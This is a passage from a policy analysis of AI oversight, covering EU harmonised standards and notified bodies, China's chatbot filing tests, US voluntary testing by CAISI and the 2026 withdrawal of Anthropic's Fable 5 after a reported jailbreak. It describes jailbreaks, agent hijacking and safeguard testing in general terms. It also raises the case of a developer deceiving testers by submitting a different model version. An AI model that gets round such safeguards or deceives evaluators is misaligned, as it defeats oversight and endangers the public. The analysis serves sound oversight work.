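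The small number of developers is also bad for competition, as Clark and Hadfield acknowledge. If four regulators shared twelve developers equally, each would have three clients, and a regulator that failed one model could lose a third of its income.

A single body with compulsory membership would stop developers from shopping for a lenient regulator, but it would also end the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. If the industry captured that body, developers and officials would have no alternative. A compromise would be to have one public set of pass marks and several testing organisations, with someone other than the developer choosing which one tests each model. Testers could still compete to invent better methods, and the government could give more work to those that found problems others had missed. For frontier models this looks better than letting developers choose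 their tester, though that choice is central to the idea of a regulatory market.

### How voluntary a lawsuit shield is

Ball describes certification as voluntary, since a developer can refuse it and risk lawsuits instead. If courts rarely held developers responsible for misuse, many would refuse because the legal protection would be worth little. But refusing would be so dangerous if one lawsuit could ruin a company that certification would be close to compulsory. American courts have not settled how far developers are liable for misuse.

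Customers could add to the pressure on developers to get certified. Ball expects certification to help developers sell to large companies, especially in regulated industries. A bank, for example, might refuse to buy an uncertified model. NASD's dealer discounts put similar pressure on brokerage firms to join, but about a thousand stayed out, which suggests that even a valuable benefit would not persuade every AI developer to seek certification.

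Those developers could well be the ones that most need testing. A company with few assets has less to lose from a lawsuit, and so does a foreign company that American victims would struggle to sue. Ball thinks courts would tend to hold developers of open models liable however careful they were, since a developer can always put stronger safeguards on a closed model. Legal protection would be especially valuable to these developers, but they would also find it harder to earn a certificate because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards.

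NASD's members funded the incentive to join by giving up some of their own profit on each discounted trade, whereas a lawsuit shield takes compensation away from people injured by AI. A more generous shield will attract more developers but take more from those people. California ended up with almost no shield, so its scheme is truly voluntary, but developers have little legal reason to use it. A legislature that wants every frontier developer tested could require testing directly, as several federal bills of 2026 would, and leave the right to sue intact.

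## 2021 to 2026: private standards and testers under binding law in the European Union and China

The European Union and China both regulate AI by binding law but leave much of the technical detail to standards that their legislators did not write. In the EU, private organisations draft the standards and private companies certify some products, but frontier models do not need approval before release. In China, companies must clear a public chatbot with the regulator before release, though the testing is mostly for forbidden content in its answers.

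### The European method

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the details to private standards organisations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI it works like this:

1. The law states what a product must achieve. The AI Act of 2024, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure.
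2. The Commission asks one or more of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write standards that meet those requirements.
3. Experts in a technical committee draft the standards by consensus. Commission officials attend and advise but have no vote, and anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect.
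5. A company that follows this harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume its product meets the requirements the standard covers.
6. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks the standard falls short, it can object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

A company can ignore the standard and prove in some other way that its product complies, but that means more work and less certainty.

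The Commission has less control over the text of standards than the SEC has over FINRA's rules. It can refuse a standard but can't rewrite the technical content, much as FERC, the electricity regulator, can only send a draft back to NERC. Unlike FERC, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" under the AI Act if the standards are missing or inadequate.

### When a private standard becomes law

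In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. The case arose after stone under the floors of a Dublin youth centre swelled and cracked the building. The builder sued the supplier, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for that kind of stone. A private organisation had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and controlled its publication. American judges look for similar public control when they decide whether a private regulator is lawful.

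Standards organisations sell copies of their standards, so people might have to pay to read part of the law. Two non-profit groups asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law required disclosure.

The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it must disclose standards that have legal effect, but not drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It argued that releasing those would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. The public can therefore read a finished AI standard, but not the records that would show who argued for a weaker version.

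Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. The Commission pointed to a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But it had no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A head count also can't show who does most of the drafting or who pays the consultants. In a decision dated 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but suggested ways for the Commission to push for more openness.

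### Late standards and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

When about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission had also considered using an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a shortcut, but rejected it because its concept of risk was too different from the AI Act's. The international standard largely covers risks to the organisation that uses it, whereas the Act covers harm to people.

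The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of ETUC, a trade union confederation that leads JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, reports that the technical board above JTC 21 took two decisions in autumn 2025 to support the delayed work. The standards organisations also agreed that they could publish a draft without a separate final vote if it passed the vote at the public enquiry stage.

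The European Union published the first harmonised standard under the AI Act in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how a company organises its work, so it doesn't specify how accurate or robust a particular system must be. The other standards were still in preparation.

By then the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to explain. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, blames the delay partly on late standards and partly on member states that had not set up their authorities in time. The new dates are:

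- **2 December 2027**, instead of 2 August 2026, for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams.
- **2 August 2028**, instead of 2 August 2027, for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, so companies have a reason to release early.

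Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that a later start date does not fix this. Someone who supports the requirements could still object to the postponement, because it leaves people without the Act's protection for longer.

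JTC 21's delay helped to suspend the law, although the committee had no formal power to suspend it. The Commission could have written common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to and suggested guidance instead. An American law that relied on a private body for AI standards could be delayed in the same way. Congress could reduce this risk by having the supervising agency adopt temporary standards if the private body missed its deadline.

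### Who needs an outside certificate

A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a member state designates to check products against EU law. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the developer checks its own system and declares that it complies, without involving a notified body.

Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition, are the exception among the listed uses. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that a developer may check its own biometric system if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications. Otherwise, an outside examiner called a notified body must assess the system. If the relevant standards are still missing in December 2027, more companies will need an outside assessment.

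AI in a regulated product falls under the rules for that product. If a surgical robot already needs a certificate from a notified body, that body will also examine the robot's AI. The 2026 amendments clarify that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself require outside certification.

A developer that needs a notified body can normally choose which one to use, and pays its fee. This arrangement has the same weakness as credit rating, although member states supervise notified bodies and can withdraw their designation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the public authority checks it itself.

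The 2026 amendments introduced a better arrangement for a small group of systems. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, became responsible for outside assessments of certain high-risk systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models or include in very large online platforms. The Commission must assign the testing to notified bodies, and it can immediately withdraw the work from one that does it badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly but does not choose it, much as the Gujarat experiment took the choice of auditor away from the factory. The arrangement will probably apply mainly to biometrics, since few other systems in this group need an outside assessment.

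### The PIP breast implants

The best-known case about a notified body's duties involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants. PIP's founder later went to prison.

A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the visits. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland and argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the industrial silicone.

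In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court left each country to decide whether patients could claim compensation. Schmitt lost in Germany, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

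Earlier law allowed unannounced audits, but a notified body that depends on manufacturers for business has little reason to conduct them unless it must. An EU law on medical devices, adopted in 2017, requires at least one every five years. The AI Act's procedure provides for periodic audits and allows additional tests, but doesn't require unannounced audits.

An AI developer could deceive testers more easily than PIP did, by giving them one version of a model and customers another. Testing bodies should therefore be required to compare the two versions, including through unannounced checks after release. PIP's case also shows that reviewing a company's procedures is not enough if nobody examines the product.

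### General-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

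By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for these models. One likely obstacle is its checklist for such standards, which requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. These requirements are hard to meet with frontier-model tests, because their scores vary with the set-up.

Instead, developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, academics and campaign groups. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

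The safety chapter covers four main dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before release, a developer must test its model for these dangers and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process, or the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator.

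The developer chooses the evaluators, and no evaluator can veto a release. The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release, but doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. In some circumstances, the full report can arrive up to 15 working days after release.

The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance. Developers must give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. The roles will achieve little if employees' concerns never reach the regulator, as at Boeing.

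Signing the Code is a convenient way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. Meta can try to show compliance by other means. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the Code through implementing legislation, on the grounds that codes have only limited legal effect.

**No one in the EU has to approve a general-purpose model before its release.** The Commission's main powers over these models apply afterwards. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and they are considerable:

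- **Information.** The European Commission's *Article 91* allows requests for documents and other information from the developer.
- **Testing.** The AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* sets out. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.
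- **Withdrawal.** The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission tell a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or take it off the market.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than CAISI's. But withdrawing a model does little good if criminals have already used it or downloaded its weights.

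### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before offering the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers any general chatbot. The requirement applies to public services rather than models, so companies can still develop models or use them internally without filing.

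The technical requirements come from TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity. Companies and research institutes help draft its standards, but the committee works under the state, so China has no real equivalent of CEN or FINRA. TC260 issued a detailed technical document in February 2024. A national standard that largely follows it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have little choice about following it because officials use these requirements to judge filings.

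The 2024 document lists 31 risks and asks each company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. It sets these pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5 per cent refused |

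The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to answer anything controversial. The test's questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

Of the 31 risks, 17 concern either violations of "core socialist values" or discrimination. The violations include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The other 14 risks cover matters including trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The document also tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for those dangers.

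The company runs the tests itself or hires someone to run them. It then sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials test the service themselves before the national office completes the filing. Companies that build a service on an already filed model usually need only a simpler local registration. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the full filing.

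"Filing" works as a licence rather than a notification, since the company can't lawfully launch the service until the authorities accept the filing. The official retest serves the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat. The system shows that a government can test hundreds of AI services before release, at least for unacceptable answers.

Dangerous capabilities need a different kind of test. A chatbot can pass the first Chinese test with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate replies, but even one complete and correct answer about biological weapons could be too many.

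### Comparison with the American proposals

| System | Who writes the standard | Who tests before release | Who can refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk biometric systems | CEN and CENELEC; the Commission accepts or refuses the text | The developer, or a notified body if the developer has not fully applied the standards | A notified body, where the law requires its certificate |
| EU, frontier models | Independent experts wrote the voluntary Code | The developer and, in most cases, evaluators it chooses | Nobody; the Commission can act afterwards |
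| China, public chatbots | TC260, a state committee | The developer or a tester it hires, then officials | The Cyberspace Administration |
| American FINRA-style proposals | A private body, with an agency's approval | Mainly the private body, in some versions with government laboratories | The private body or the agency, depending on the proposal |

The FINRA-style proposals most resemble Europe's system for certifying products, in which private organisations write the standards and do some of the testing under public supervision. A face-recognition system may need an outside certificate under this system. The EU has not used it for frontier models, which are the subject of the American proposals, so even a model that could help someone attack a power grid does not need a certificate.

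China is the only one of the three with a working system for refusing release. The First Amendment would almost certainly prevent an American version from copying its political tests, but the procedure might be easier to adopt. The developer runs a published set of tests, and a public agency repeats some of them before deciding. For frontier models, the agency would also need secret tests and far more expertise than checking for forbidden answers requires.

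The European rules already affect American developers, because they apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A company that refused to cooperate with a voluntary American testing body could still have to give the AI Office access to its model. If an American body were independent enough, its tests might count as the outside evaluation that the Code requires. That would give developers a commercial reason to take part before Congress required them to.

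## July 2023 to September 2026: voluntary testing of AI models by governments

Since 2024 the US federal government has tested AI models that developers agree to hand over. American developers don't need the kind of approval that Chinese companies must get before launching a chatbot. But in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back another.

### From company promises to government access

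In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made promises to the Biden administration, which published them in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Company staff and outside experts would red-team each major new model for dangers such as help with biological weapons or an ability to copy itself. The company would publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests, leaving out anything too dangerous to make public. The promises covered only models more powerful than any already released. Companies were not required to give the government access to a model, and each could choose its own testers.

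Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. (Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.) The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It signed its first agreements with developers on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the institute their major new models before and after release, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could stop sending models.

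In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. CAISI was still to test models under voluntary agreements, but it had to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also had to assess foreign models and resist foreign regulation that might burden American companies.

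In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testers can then measure what a model can do separately from how well it refuses. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements to match the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

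| Arrangement | Access for the government | Duration | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises, July 2023 | None | Until regulation covers the same issues | The company reports on each major model |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | No term announced | No rule announced |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards | No term announced | No rule announced |

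CAISI was politically weak even as its access grew. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation.

### What the early tests found

The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and published the results. The American team tested o1 on 40 public hacking exercises. The model solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison. The American team also tried publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) on Claude, and most worked.

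In a 2025 test, CAISI staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. They combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them, but the product was already in public use. Voluntary testing can work well in a case like this, because the developer wants to fix the problem and can do so cheaply. The arrangement faces a much harder test when the remedy is to delay a flagship model.

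### Why April 2026 mattered

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These organisations could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about the model, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

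In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

On at least one measure, a competitor caught up in less than seven months. On 26 June, less than three months after the announcement, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the company's new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on an exploitation benchmark while producing about a third as much text. One developer's restraint may therefore give defenders only a short head start.

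The restriction also showed how little say the government had. Anthropic decided that the model was too dangerous for general release and chose which organisations could use it. This gave the administration, which had resisted AI regulation, a reason to want its own procedure.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign a testing order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he cancelled the event because he thought the text might weaken America's lead over China. He signed a later version on 2 June without a ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two versions nearly identical. The review period did shrink during drafting. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model.

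The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to design the new system. They were the Treasury, the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The system has four parts:

1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and set a threshold.
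2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
3. **Access.** The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. **Early users.** The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

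The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, though much of the press coverage described them as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long the public must wait after the partners receive a model, so a developer that followed every step could keep it from ordinary customers for well over a month.

The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that gave excellent help with biological weapons but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. The order also gave CAISI no role of its own, requiring only that the Commerce Department be consulted through NIST. According to Gizmodo, some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that a new group would repeat CAISI's work.

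Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, approved of the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that the NSA director had too much discretion. He worried that an administration could "weaponize" the designation against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

The order's best-known clause provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause prevents officials from using that section to require licences, but it does not ban licensing altogether. Another clause preserves the departments' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

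### Two models withdrawn after three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

The American government and the British institute both tested Fable's safeguards before release. They and other testers, including Anthropic's own staff, spent thousands of hours in total testing them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They were looking mainly for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, and did not find one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company told the government about the release several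 times and officials did not object.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. When that failed, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

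A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that night.

#### The legal authority

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, without public notice, that it now needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found this legal framework plausible on its face and identified the letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

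Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published after the letter became public, is more sceptical. One rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreigner. More fundamentally, someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model itself, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department's best reply may be that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on many of its answers.

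Congress has not settled the question. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted that existing law covered it. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the letter on 23 June.

#### The evidence and the repair

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said it could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

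Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company then tested its claim. Amazon's method had led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all eight succeeded. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted.

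The comparison comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but it is sensible because a jailbreak is most dangerous when it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. This one apparently did not. Officials could still worry that someone who got past the safeguards once would get further with more time.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for forbidden requests, to stop Amazon's method. It blocked the method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The government's testers at CAISI evaluated both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had been in place when the Commerce Department acted. Anthropic reports that they found both "extraordinarily strong".

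The department let a set of approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those organisations. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after being unavailable for about two and a half weeks.

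In return, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. The department kept the right to bring the controls back if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with the tests, and computing power to run them.

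The dispute showed that nobody had an agreed way to decide which jailbreaks justify withdrawing a model, a gap that a standards body could fill. Anthropic began drafting a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on the first measure. But companies that sell AI models would be writing the scale that governments use to judge them.

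### OpenAI's staggered release

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still under restriction. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

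OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested names and the government responded to them. The company said it did not want this process to become the norm for releasing models, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

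OpenAI's own tests gave some reason for caution, but no obvious reason to stop the release. The flagship version, Sol, found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, along with some components of an attack. It did not assemble a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. The company also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

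CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a "green light", and general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. The government has not published the tests or explained what they added to OpenAI's own, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

### How voluntary the reviews were

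The Fable letter was compulsory. Anthropic could have faced criminal penalties for ignoring it, even if a court might later have found it unlawful.

The request to OpenAI is harder to classify. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the company had needed approval: "No such permission is required or granted". On this account, companies alone decide about releases. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary, and it had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic lost access to its models.

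But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best product off the market within hours of that company's refusal to cooperate. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source saying the government had warned OpenAI not to release the model without approval. An official had told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. OpenAI was free to refuse in the sense that no known order forbade the release, but it had good reason to expect such an order if it refused.

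OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal appeal if officials said no, whereas brokers deciding whether to join the National Association of Securities Dealers could at least read its rules and work out what they would lose by staying out. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, described the government's approach to Fortune as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" one.

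Anthropic's experience also weakens the incentive to cooperate. The company gave the government early access and told officials the release date, but still lost the model three days later. Developers that submit to testing will want to know what protection a good result gives them, and in June 2026 it gave Anthropic very little. A regulator must nevertheless be able to reopen a decision when new evidence justifies it.

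Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in statute and based on technical facts. Several 2026 bills would give CAISI powers of that kind.

### Secret results and a secret framework

The June ban on publishing CAISI's evaluations came days after the executive order, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the ban. In a letter of 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to reverse the decision, arguing that publication helps America compete in AI. His office announced the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

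The halt was either partial or temporary, because NIST later posted CAISI's work on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, and GLM-5.3, released in August. For Fable, however, the public has had to rely on Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of the safeguards. A developer that can describe a favourable government test in its own words gets much of the benefit of a certificate, even though the public cannot check the description.

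The administration also kept the testing framework confidential. Twenty-eight organisations wrote to President Trump on 9 September asking him to release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, whose signatories included the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right.

They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework for national security, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could lead to regulatory capture. They also argued that Congress needed to see it because members were drafting laws on the same subject.

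There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, but an attacker would seem to gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a developer can challenge it. FINRA publishes its rules on such matters, and even the nuclear industry's secretive inspectors tell each plant owner its grade. A start-up can ask whether its model is covered under the June order, but if the government has not shared the framework with it, it cannot plan for the answer.

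## 2024 to 2026: what pre-release tests can and cannot establish

Current tests can give a regulator good reason to hold a model back, but they can't establish that it is safe to release. If testers get a model to break into a computer network, they know it can. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have found the right way to draw it out.

The British institute's work on safeguards shows how much test results can depend on the testers' effort. In December 2025 the UK government reported that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. Between two generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. That was an improvement, but a tester who stopped after an hour might have passed a model that a more patient attacker could jailbreak the same day.

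Even a positive result needs interpretation, as in the dispute over whether the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get from weaker public models.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a model goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of $n$ trials without any failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ that would make such a clean run only 5 per cent likely:

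$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a rate just under 1 per cent would produce about 10,000 failures in a million attempts.

| Independent trials, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that limit allows in a million attempts |
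|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 |
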